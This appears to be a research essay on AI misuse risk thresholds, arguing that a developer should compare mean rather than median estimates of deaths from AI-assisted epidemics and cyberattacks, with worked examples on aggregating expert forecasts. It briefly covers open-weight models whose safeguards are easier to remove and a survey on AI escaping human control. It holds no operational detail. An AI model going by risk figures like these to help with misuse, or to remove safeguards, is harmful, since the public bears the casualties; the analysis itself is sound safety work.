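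Intent is especially hard to estimate because researchers have to infer it from events that are only loosely related. Righetti averages two methods, one based on the frequency of rare crimes such as mass shootings and serial murder, and the other on the number of people with relevant beliefs and the rate at which extremists act on theirs. For US adults, the second method gives a median of 0.1 attempts a year, with an interval from 0.0056 to 1.7, and a mean of 0.46. This estimate of intent is slightly more uncertain than the final estimate of deaths, which can be narrower because it combines both methods and three groups of people. Righetti doesn't expect further work to reduce the uncertainty much.

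A mean can mislead if it is the mean of the wrong quantity. Righetti also expresses the result of the same calculation as the number of years until one attempt. This is 10 years at the median rate and about two years at the mean rate of 0.46 a year. But the mean of the waiting times themselves is 47 years, because a few very low rates produce very long waits. Averaging waiting times therefore makes attempts seem much rarer than averaging rates does, even though the simulations are the same. For a limit on harm per year, the relevant mean is the mean rate, because harm per year is proportional to the rate.

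High values also reinforce each other. Righetti tested this by changing only the science graduates' figures and keeping everything else at its level without AI. If their laboratory success rate alone rises to 10%, the estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share who would try rises, to one per million, it stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. Nobody can measure this combination in a laboratory, and Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate of the total risk.

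### Other estimates

Published estimates disagree partly because they report different statistics. One AI safety researcher has guessed that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year "in expectation" than if developers released no such models and protected their closed models well. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, which makes its safeguards easier to remove.

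The guess is stated "in expectation", which refers to a mean, and it is twice Righetti's approximate mean increase of 49,000 deaths. It is eight times Righetti's increase of 12,000, but that figure is a difference between medians. The remaining twofold difference could easily come from scope, since Righetti counts only epidemics caused by individuals and very small groups. The guess came without a range, so its median is unknown. If it were as uncertain as the worked distribution, its median would be about 24,000, and the invented developer could release the model if it judged by the median.

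A reply compared the guess with the historical record. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year. At that rate, the 2025 population would have 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%. This at least compares one mean with another. Comparing the guess with deaths in a typical year would make it look far larger, because most years have no major pandemic.

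The historical record is heavy-tailed too. If the 1918 influenza killed 32 million people out of about 1.8 billion, it accounts for roughly half of the average over 124 years. Other ways of estimating the background risk also give very different answers. The baseline of Glennerster and colleagues implies about 240,000 expected deaths a year from pandemics, so 100,000 more would be an increase of about 40%. Comparing the guess with background deaths gives a sense of scale but doesn't help to decide whether the guess is right. Even a 4% increase may be unacceptable when the number of deaths is already very large.

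In a larger survey that Righetti used as a check, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by people, including by laboratory accidents. The median estimate was about 0.3% without further AI progress and around 2% in the scenario most similar to Righetti's. This is another kind of median, taken across different people's probabilities, and it doesn't measure how uncertain any one of them was.

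Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose a score for biological misuse that is meant to resemble expected casualties per incident, and a cumulative version for casualties over a period, such as a year in the United States. Both scores are therefore meant to behave like means. The per-incident score can't be compared directly with a yearly limit because it leaves out how often incidents happen.

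Kim and Potluri also list the average number of casualties per event for biological attacks since 1975. Such averages can badly understate a heavy-tailed risk. According to figures that Righetti cites, attacks between 1970 and 2019 mostly involved anthrax, salmonella and ricin, killed nine people in total, and started no epidemics. Suppose that one attack in a hundred would kill a million people and the rest would kill almost nobody. The true mean would be 10,000 deaths per attack, but there would be a 74% chance that a record of 30 attacks contained no disaster and averaged close to zero deaths. A score that took its severities from such a record would be calculated as a mean but would greatly understate the expected harm.

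Cyberattacks are more common than biological attacks, so there is more evidence for modelling them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains nine risk models built by the research organisation SaferAI. They estimate how the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage change with an AI model's score on two tests of hacking ability. The estimates come partly from human experts and partly from LLMs acting as simulated experts, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them. SaferAI defines risk as the expected annual impact, which is a mean, but its charts for a ransomware scenario show the median annual damage. A reader could easily mistake one for the other, as with Righetti's expected deaths.

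SaferAI's models also treat their factors as independent. In practice, attackers may prefer the most profitable kinds of attack, so frequency and damage may rise together. With lognormal factors, this correlation would raise the mean but not the median, so a chart of medians could look the same whether or not the model included it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is more explicit about the statistic, arguing that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm. It applies the six steps of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which lead from a scenario description to an estimate of expected harm. For cyberattacks, it calibrates the model with data from past incidents and from tests in simulated networks. For biological misuse, it uses the same structure but finds too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

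## How should several experts' estimates be combined?

Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is one person's estimate. A developer would probably consult several experts. It would then need to choose a statistic twice, once to summarise each expert's distribution and once to combine the experts' estimates. "Mean" and "median" can refer to either step.

Suppose three experts give lognormal harm estimates with medians of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths a year. Each estimate has a log standard deviation of 1, so its mean is 1.6 times its median. The developer could get four different results from combining these estimates.

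| Statistic for each expert | Median across experts | Arithmetic mean across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10,000 | 37,000 |
| Mean | 16,000 | 61,000 |

With the hypothetical developer's limit of 25,000, the release passes in the middle column and fails in the last one, so the verdict depends entirely on how the developer combines the experts' estimates. If the experts agreed but were each very unsure, the verdict would depend instead on the statistic used to summarise each expert's estimate. A company that promises to use "the mean" therefore has to say both how it summarises each expert's estimate and how it combines the results.

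### Combining single probabilities

Many surveys ask each expert for a single probability, so the only remaining step is to combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1% and the arithmetic mean is 2.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, is 0.25%. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, expected deaths per year are 2,500 using the median, 6,300 using the geometric mean and 56,000 using the arithmetic mean.

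Forecasters who like the geometric mean usually apply it to odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. Averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.26% in this example. This is close to the geometric mean of the probabilities, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small. Forecasters use odds so that the combined probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. If one expert gives a coin a 99% chance of heads and another gives it 1%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10% for heads and also about 10% for tails, while averaging log odds gives 50% for each. *Aggregating forecasts* notes that rescaling the two geometric means to add up to 100% has the same effect.

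The three rules respond very differently to extreme answers.

| Change to the five answers | Median | Average of log odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.26% | 2.2% |
| Highest rises from 10% to 50% | 0.1% | 0.40% | 10.2% |
| Highest falls from 10% to 1% | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 2.2% |

The highest answer supplies 89% of the original arithmetic mean, and lowering the lowest answer hardly changes that mean. Averaging log odds gives very low answers as much influence as very high ones. With this method, if one expert answered exactly zero, the combined figure would be zero whatever the others answered.

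The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging log odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, the combined estimate must be 5.5%. Averaging log odds is easier to defend when each expert has seen part of the evidence and the truth probably lies somewhere between their estimates.

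Averaging log odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both experts learn something that is five times as probable if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Their odds rise fivefold, which takes their probabilities to 4.8% and 36%. Averaging log odds gives 14% whether the developer combines the experts' estimates before or after they update. Averaging probabilities gives 22.5% if the developer combines them first and 20.3% if the experts update first.

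Reweighting the experts removes this inconsistency. The expert who said 10% had, in effect, also given the new evidence a higher probability, and so deserves more weight once the evidence arrives. After that adjustment, averaging probabilities gives 22.5% in either order.

### Combining whole distributions

When experts give ranges, an analyst can take the median of their answers at each percentile. Righetti combined the estimates of the study's eleven reviewers this way, following a method used by Lyon and colleagues. The pooled 95th percentile is the median of the eleven 95th percentiles, and likewise for the 5th and 50th.

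Taking the median of the experts' estimates at each percentile can remove most of the tail. In the example with three experts, the median at every percentile belongs to the middle expert, so the pooled distribution is that expert's own, with a 95th percentile of 52,000 deaths a year and a mean of 16,000. If the developer gives each expert's distribution a third of the probability instead, the pooled median stays at 10,000, but the 95th percentile rises to about 280,000 and the mean to 61,000. The median of percentiles preserves a typical expert's uncertainty but discards the disagreement between experts. The equivalent of averaging log odds for whole distributions is to take the geometric mean of the three density curves and rescale it. In this example, that also gives the middle expert's distribution.

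Some of Righetti's reviewers gave 90% intervals for the same factor that did not overlap, although they had some reason to agree with the study and with each other. They read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, spent about five hours on their own estimates, and could revise them after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Righetti accepted the risk of anchoring the reviewers to give them more information.

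The pooled figures are for deaths per year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Group | Without AI help | With help in the laboratory and with planning |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |
| The six subject-matter experts | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

A lognormal distribution with the full group's median and relative width has a mean of about 45,000 deaths a year with AI help. The hypothetical developer's release would pass if judged by the reviewers' median of 8,000 but fail if judged by the mean. The same is true with Righetti's own estimate.

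The same calculation for the six experts implies that AI help would reduce the mean from about 122,000 deaths a year to 67,000, which makes no sense. Centring the curves on the intervals instead of the medians makes the mean rise from 90,000 to 160,000. The pooled percentiles can come from different experts, so they may not fit any single curve, and a mean reconstructed from them can be badly wrong. A developer that wants a mean should collect the experts' full distributions before combining them.

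A median is also unstable when experts split into two nearly equal groups. If six of eleven people say 95% and five say 5%, the median is 95%. If one person switches from 95% to 5%, the median drops to 5%, while the arithmetic mean moves only from 54% to 46%. Righetti found a split between two groups in answers about whether a virus design capable of starting an epidemic already exists, and gave those answers little weight, partly because some participants had found the question ambiguous.

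### What a large survey's median leaves out

The participants in the larger survey Righetti used as a check had not seen Righetti's estimates. Williams and colleagues conducted the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and published it in 2025. They asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how that probability would change in thirteen scenarios where LLMs had gained some new ability.

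In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters' results were similar.

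The summary reports medians across people, and the bars on its main chart are 95% confidence intervals for those medians. The bars show how much the median might move with a different sample of experts, but not how far apart the experts were. If three of the experts who answered above 0.3% had said 20%, they alone would have contributed 1.3 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, more than four times the median. A developer therefore can't get an expected value by multiplying 0.3% by a death toll.

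The choice of people can matter as much as the rule for combining their estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the population. Superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 1.5%, and experts put it at 8%. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part. In a mixed group, the median would depend heavily on how many of each the organisers invited.

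No rule for combining estimates can correct an error that most participants share. Most people in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median, the average log odds and the arithmetic mean of those forecasts would all have been too late. The 0.3% baseline probably reflects the same mistake, since people who expected the ability after 2030 would have given it little weight in a forecast for 2028. In 2026 the institute again concluded, from general AI benchmarks, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

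### The typical risk and the average risk

In 2022 a health economist argued that people who multiply uncertain probabilities tend to overestimate the risk of an AI system escaping human control and permanently disempowering humanity. The argument applies to any chain of uncertain steps. The economist asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, including that making a system safe is hard and that an unsafe one could overpower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

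The economist then ran 5,000 simulations, each drawing one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%. One answer of 10% cuts the product tenfold, and a high answer elsewhere can't offset it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Averaging the log odds of the 5,000 results gave 1.6%. The economist offered this as the community's best estimate, but cared more about the shape of the distribution, and advised funders to find out whether the true risk is high or low instead of planning for a middling average.

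Critics replied that decisions should be based on the average. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations. Those simulations alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the simulations was 9.65%.

One critic illustrated the point with a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is therefore 25%, and the bet gains $5 on average. Averaging log odds instead gives a 9% chance, which would make the bet appear to lose $11 on average.

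Another objection was that the simulations mixed different people's answers. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Drawing each step's probability at random from either person lowers the average to 2.6%, because it mostly produces combinations of views that neither person holds. The effect was smaller in the real data, but still large.

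| How the answers were multiplied | Average of log odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from different people | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The economist accepted that correlated answers were the method's main weakness. The log-odds figure was also very sensitive to low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised the figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

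The economist's description of the distribution still holds despite the objections about averaging. The most probable situation can be low-risk even when the average risk is high, just as a value drawn from the worked distribution has about an 80% chance of being below the mean. This is useful for deciding what to study next. But the critics were right that a limit on expected harm requires the arithmetic mean, and the developer should keep each expert's answers together when calculating it.

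### Which rule forecasts best?

In two large comparisons of forecasting records, averaging log odds predicted outcomes better than averaging probabilities or taking the median. *Aggregating forecasts* credits Satopää and colleagues with the empirical case for averaging log odds and Allard and colleagues with a theoretical one. A 1970s experiment found little difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds, possibly because the probabilities were in a range where the two methods give nearly the same result.

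Satopää and colleagues got their best results by also multiplying the combined log odds by a factor between 1.16 and 3.92, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. This makes sense when people have reached similar conclusions from different evidence, because together they have more reason for confidence than any one of them alone. For a rare disaster, it lowers the estimate drastically. A factor of 1.5 would reduce the five experts' combined estimate from 0.26% to 0.013%, which is below four of their five individual answers.

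It is doubtful that these results carry over to rare events. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 2.2% scores only 0.0005 worse than one of 0.1%. Raising a forecast from 60% to 70% for an event that does happen improves the score by 0.07, 140 times as much. A rule could therefore score best in a large tournament of ordinary questions while being wrong about rare disasters by a factor of twenty.

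The mean and median differ most for rare disasters, so waiting for enough outcomes to test them would take too long. If the true chance of an epidemic is 2.2% a year, there is about an even chance of none in 30 years, and the median forecast of 0.1% would then score better than a correct forecast of 2.2%.

Researchers can check forecasts of the intermediate steps much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and found superforecasters more accurate than biosecurity or virology experts. That is some reason to give superforecasters more weight on similar questions, but the comparison didn't test their judgement about terrorists' motives or the severity of an epidemic.

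After seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. The choice of rule matters less when the estimates are closer together. If the five experts' answers became 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 1%, the median would be 0.3% and the arithmetic mean 0.42%. However, some of the narrowing may come from participants copying each other, which would not make anyone's estimate more accurate.

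## Why compare the mean with a threshold?

After combining its own analysis and its experts' views into one distribution, a developer has to pick the number to compare with its limit. The most basic argument for the mean comes from probability theory. If an event's true probability is unknown, the probability to assign to the event is the mean of the candidate values.

### One probability from several candidates

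In the earlier two-rate example, analysts gave an 80% probability to an attack rate of 0.1% a year and a 20% probability to a rate of 5%. An attack next year could happen with the low rate or with the high rate. Only one of the rates can be true, so the probabilities of these two cases add up. This is the law of total probability:

P(attack) = P(low rate) × P(attack if low) + P(high rate) × P(attack if high)

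= 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108.

The result, 1.08%, is the mean of the two rates. Among 10,000 situations that look identical to the analysts, about 8,000 have the low rate and produce 8 attacks, while 2,000 have the high rate and produce 100. The total is 108 attacks, or 1.08%. Someone who used the median rate of 0.1% would expect 10 attacks.

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) applies this reasoning to nuclear power plant failures. Howard treats the unknown rate as the number an analyst would adopt as the probability if they knew it. To be logically consistent, the analyst must then use the mean of that number as the probability of a single event, and Howard explicitly rejects the median.

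Medians of probabilities can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three theories are equally probable. One gives a 10% chance of a small attack and no chance of a large one, another gives a 10% chance of a large attack and no chance of a small one, and the third gives no chance of either. The median chance of a small attack is zero, and so is the median chance of a large one, but the median chance of either is 10%. The means are consistent, at 3.3% for each kind of attack and 6.7% for either.

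The mean rate is not always enough for repeated events. In the two-rate example, the chance of attacks in both of the next two years is 0.05%, about four times what squaring 1.08% would give. An attack in the first year would make the high rate much more probable, raising the chance of another in the second year to 4.6%. Howard found a similar effect for nuclear plants. The company should therefore keep the whole distribution, although the mean is enough to calculate expected deaths over any number of years.

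Another weakness of the median over rates is that it depends on how analysts divide uncertainty between chance and ignorance. Suppose the 5% rate applies only when a certain kind of terrorist group is active. If such a group is either always active or never active, the analysts are unsure of the rate, and their median is 1,000 deaths a year. If there is a fresh 20% chance each year that a group is active, the yearly rate is known to be 1.08%, and the median is 10,800. The chance of an attack next year is the same in both cases, but with a limit of 5,000 deaths, the release passes only in the first case.

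In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing methods for estimating earthquake risk compared a detailed model of unknown faults with a simple model of random earthquakes. The detailed model contains much more uncertainty about the rate, even when the two have about the same mean. The panel considered the choice between such models "essentially arbitrary", so a decision based on the median is partly arbitrary too. It compared the situation to a coin toss, where a sensible person would keep the same bet before the toss, when the uncertainty is all chance, and after it, when the coin is still covered and the uncertainty is all ignorance.

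The panel made an exception for cases where the mean might change during a project. If a building's estimated risk later rises above the legal limit, the owner has to pay for expensive reinforcement, but if the estimate falls, the owner gains little. This is a reason to build more strongly than today's mean requires. Something similar applies to an open-weight model, which a developer can't recall if later evidence shows that the higher rate is correct. The exception supports extra caution, so it doesn't help the case for the median.

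All of this assumes that analysts can assign probabilities to rates. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) proposes that scientists instead state their confidence in sets of probabilities. Like the earlier objection to such probabilities, this proposal counts equally against the mean and the median.

### Adding up releases

Ten companies each release a model that has a 10% chance of causing a million deaths, independently of the others. The median number of deaths from each release is zero. But the chance that none of the ten causes a disaster is only 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 39%, so the median total is one million deaths. A regulator who checked each release against a limit on median deaths would approve all ten.

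The mean is 100,000 deaths for each release and one million for the total. Means add up in this way whether or not the risks are independent. A regulator who wants to keep the total below some figure can therefore divide that figure among the companies, and a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a product into ten smaller releases.

A supporter of the median could avoid this problem by averaging over chance first, which gives 100,000 expected deaths for each release. This doesn't work if the 10% represents doubt about the rate. Suppose each release has a 10% probability of causing a million expected deaths a year and a 90% probability of causing none. If the doubts are independent, the median over rates is again zero for each release and one million for the total. The effect is smaller for heavy-tailed estimates. For ten independent releases with the worked distribution, the medians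 add up to 140,000 deaths a year, but the median of the total is more than 300,000, and its mean is about 574,000.

In reality, the releases wouldn't be independent, because they would share some unknowns, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. In the extreme case, all ten disasters happen together or not at all, so there is a 10% chance of ten million deaths. The median of the total is then zero, while the mean is still one million. To calculate the median of the total, a regulator would have to know how closely the risks are linked, which is even harder to estimate than the risks themselves.

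### Safeguards for the worst cases

Suppose the invented developer adopts an emergency plan that would limit the damage if misuse turned out to be far worse than expected. The plan caps annual deaths at about 222,000, the 95th percentile of the worked distribution, and leaves lower outcomes unchanged. The mean falls from about 57,000 to about 39,000, and the median stays at 14,000.

Now suppose the developer could instead adopt a measure that halves the harm when it would otherwise be below 28,000 deaths a year, and does nothing in worse cases. The median would fall by half, to 7,000, but the mean would fall by only about 5%, or 3,000 deaths a year. If the developer chose by the median, it would pick this measure over a plan that prevents six times as many expected deaths.

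The median can also stay the same when a model becomes more dangerous. A new feature that made the worst 5% of outcomes ten times worse would raise the mean to about 320,000 deaths a year without changing the median.

The choice of statistic also affects whether the developer has a reason to improve the plan. Its release already passes on the median. To pass on the mean, the developer would need a plan that capped harm at about 68,000 deaths a year, which would bring the mean below 25,000. It could also reduce harm across the whole range, which would lower both statistics.

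A developer's plan for outcomes that are expected to be rare may reduce the estimated tail without reducing the actual risk, because nobody can easily test such a plan. If the mean is used, the developer then gets credit for a claim that may be false. This is a good reason to demand evidence for the plan, but if the median were used, even a plan that works would get no credit.

### Weighing harm against benefit

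Companies release models because they expect benefits, some of which may save lives. Suppose the worked distribution describes the harm of a release that would certainly save 30,000 lives a year through better medical research. The release has about a 67% chance of saving lives on net, and the median net effect is 16,000 lives saved. The mean net effect is 27,000 lives lost, because the benefit is fixed at 30,000 lives and the harm can be far larger.

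Benefits can be heavy-tailed too. A 2% chance of a discovery that saves five million lives a year has a median of zero and a mean of 100,000 lives a year. Using the median for both harm and benefit would ignore the discovery, and comparing the mean benefit with the median harm would unfairly favour release. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that the mean is always preferable when a decision needs a single number. It lists consistency with cost-benefit analysis among the mean's advantages and also appeals to existing safety goals.

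This argument applies to release thresholds even though they don't usually mention benefits, because the usual ways of choosing the limit involve averages. A company might ask how many expected deaths the benefits would justify, or compare the release with yearly deaths from an accepted activity such as driving. Either method produces a limit on the mean.

A company can't adapt such a limit for medians by lowering it to a single fixed figure, because the right figure depends on how wide the estimate is. A limit of 25,000 on the mean corresponds to a limit on the median of about 6,100 for an estimate as wide as the worked distribution, about 15,000 for a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, and about 280 for one with a log standard deviation of 3.

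### A catastrophe that happens once

A common objection to the mean is that averages describe what happens over many repetitions, whereas a civilisation may experience a catastrophe only once. On this view, if a release will most probably cause little harm, a company need not act on an average that it will never observe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two main arguments for maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability. The first is that it pays off in the long run, and the objection weakens that argument. The second uses representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. None of the conditions requires the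 choice to be repeated, so the theorems also apply to a choice someone makes only once.

Repetition also matters less than intuition suggests. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Samuelson describes offering his colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets because he would then be virtually certain to come out ahead. Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person should refuse the last bet in the series, since it is a single bet, then the one before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that people with other preferences can consistently accept a long series of good bets that they would refuse individually. The two economists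 disagree about how people value money, but both judge single bets by expected utility.

Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option will more probably leave you better off. When the alternative is to do nothing, this means acting if the median gain is positive. Under this rule, you would take a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept.

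With three options, the rule can produce a cycle in which each option loses to another. Suppose X has a 51% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 49% chance of losing 100,000, Y does nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 49% chance of saving 100,000. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z, but if X and Z are independent, Z beats X with 74% probability. Comparing medians avoids the cycle because each option has a fixed median, but it still ranks X first and Z last, even though X loses about 48,000 lives on average and Z saves about 48,000.

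### Aversion to large losses

People are often unwilling to pay as much for a gamble as its average payout. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The National Academies' *Choice Under Uncertainty* describes a version limited to a million tosses, with an expected prize of $500,000, and notes that few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play it once. The mathematicians Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that a second $1,000 is worth less to a person than the first.

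If the value of money rises with its logarithm, as Bernoulli suggested, people should be willing to pay more than the mean loss, rather than less, to avoid a risk. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of losing $90,000 in a fire. The mean loss is $900, but the owner should be willing to pay up to about $2,300 for full insurance. The median loss is zero, so an owner who went by the median would pay nothing.

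For deaths, the equivalent question is how much worse a disaster becomes as the toll rises. Suppose the badness of x deaths is proportional to x^a. If a is 1, every death counts equally, and if a is 2, a toll ten times as large is a hundred times as bad. For a lognormal harm estimate, the certain toll that would be as bad as the uncertain one is

median × exp(a × s²/2).

| Exponent a | How much worse a tenfold larger toll is | Certain toll as bad as the worked distribution |
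|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Hardly any worse | 14,000 a year |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 28,000 a year |
| 1 | 10 times | 57,000 a year |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 116,000 a year |
| 2 | 100 times | 235,000 a year |

Aversion to large losses means an exponent above 1 on the number of deaths, which gives a figure above the mean. For the invented developer's release to pass, the exponent would have to be below about 0.41, which would make a disaster with ten times as many deaths less than 2.6 times as bad. People may react to large numbers somewhat like this, but a safety limit based on that principle would be very hard to defend.

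Some philosophers think expected utility doesn't properly capture aversion to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the theory. Some of the alternatives weight each outcome by its rank as well as its probability. A cautious person using one of these would give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so their estimate of harm would also be above the mean.

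### Theories of choice by quantile

Some formal theories also describe choosing by the median or another quantile (a percentile expressed as a fraction). *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988) introduced a model in which people choose the option with the highest value at some quantile. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010) identified conditions on preferences under which a person chooses this way. The central condition is that each option has a typical outcome, and changing its other outcomes makes no difference as long as those better than the typical one stay better and those worse stay worse. Rostek describes this as a rule to "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails".

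The approach requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it works for categories such as school grades, where the distance between an A and a B has no fixed size. A quantile is also hard to manipulate. Rostek imagines a planner who asks ten citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the planner uses the mean, anyone who wants more than 0.55 should answer 1 and anyone who wants less than 0.45 should answer 0, to pull the average their way. If the planner uses the median, nobody gains by exaggerating. In Rostek's simulations, the median produced higher average welfare for every number of citizens. Resistance to manipulation is a good reason to take the median across experts who have a stake in a release, but it doesn't apply to a single analyst's probability distribution, which doesn't combine answers from different people.

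Discarding the tails causes problems when the size of the harm matters. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that expected utility and quantile choice both respect weak stochastic dominance, so they never prefer an option that is at least as likely as another to exceed any given level of harm. However, the median also treats the developer's release with the emergency plan as no better than the same release without it. Rostek accepts that quantile choice is unsuitable where the spread of outcomes matters. In Rostek's model of health insurance, people offered full cover at a fair price buy it only if they judge by the very worst outcome, because the others insure only against a typical one.

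Choosing by a quantile such as the median can also reverse a preference for an irrelevant reason. Suppose safety plan A would result in exactly 10,000 deaths, while plan B has a 60% chance of no deaths and a 40% chance of 100,000. Plan B has the lower median, zero. Now add a 40% chance that another company's model causes 50,000 deaths whichever plan is chosen, and makes the choice irrelevant. The median becomes 10,000 with plan A and 50,000 with plan B, so the median now favours plan A, although the added possibility is the same for both. The mean favours plan A in both cases.

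Using the median also creates a problem when information arrives in stages. Quantiles violate the law of iterated expectations, as *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) points out. For means, this law guarantees that today's estimate equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Suppose a release would cause either no deaths or 100,000 a year, and the developer is about to run a test. The test has a 60% chance of a good result, which would lower the probability of the high toll to 40%, and a 40% chance of a bad result, which would raise it to 90%. Before the test, that probability is 60%, so the median is 100,000 and the release fails. After a good result, the median is zero and the release passes, although the mean is still 40,000. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) develops a theory of quantile choice over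 time, but a regulator using it would still have to accept that a fairly weak test can change the verdict this much.

Even someone who accepts quantile choice has no particular reason to choose the median. In Rostek's theory, the quantile expresses a person's attitude to risk, and a more cautious person judges an option by a worse outcome, which for harm means a higher percentile. Abramson of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued on practical grounds in *Some drawbacks in using the mean probability* (1990) that the mean can hide important information about an uncertain probability, and that a high percentile such as the 85th can be a better summary. In the worked example, the 85th percentile is about 80,000 deaths a year, so the release would fail by a wider margin than it does on the mean.

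The median's clearest technical advantage is that it always exists. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) notes that expected utility is undefined for some unbounded distributions with fat tails, whereas a quantile is always defined. The mean number of deaths is always defined because deaths have an upper limit, but a company may still doubt whether its analysts know the tail well enough to calculate it.

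## Can a mean that depends on the tail be trusted?

About half of the worked distribution's mean comes from outcomes above the 95th percentile, and nobody has estimated how probable those outcomes are. Experts usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, and the probabilities of more extreme outcomes come from the curve an analyst fits to these numbers. A developer that compares the mean with its limit is therefore relying partly on the analyst's choice of curve.

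### The same percentiles with different means

The rows of the table differ only in the worst 5% of the worked distribution, the outcomes above 222,000 deaths a year, so they all have the same 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. The Pareto exponent of 0.71 is the one Marani and colleagues found for the intensity of past epidemics.

| Shape above 222,000 deaths a year | Chance of more than 10 million deaths a year | Mean deaths per year |
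|---|---|---|
| Every worse outcome counts as 222,000 | None | 39,000 |
| Lognormal, as in the worked distribution | 1 in 22,000 | 57,000 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1, capped at 8 billion | 1 in 1,300 | 111,000 |
| Pareto, exponent 0.71, capped at 100 million | 1 in 300 | 230,000 |
| Pareto, exponent 0.71, capped at 8 billion | 1 in 300 | 800,000 |

An expert choosing between the lognormal and the heaviest tail would have to know whether the chance of more than 10 million deaths a year is 1 in 22,000 or 1 in 300. No one has the experience to tell these two probabilities apart. Two competent teams with the same evidence could report means that differ by a factor of 14, and a team that wanted a particular verdict could often get it by choosing a convenient tail.

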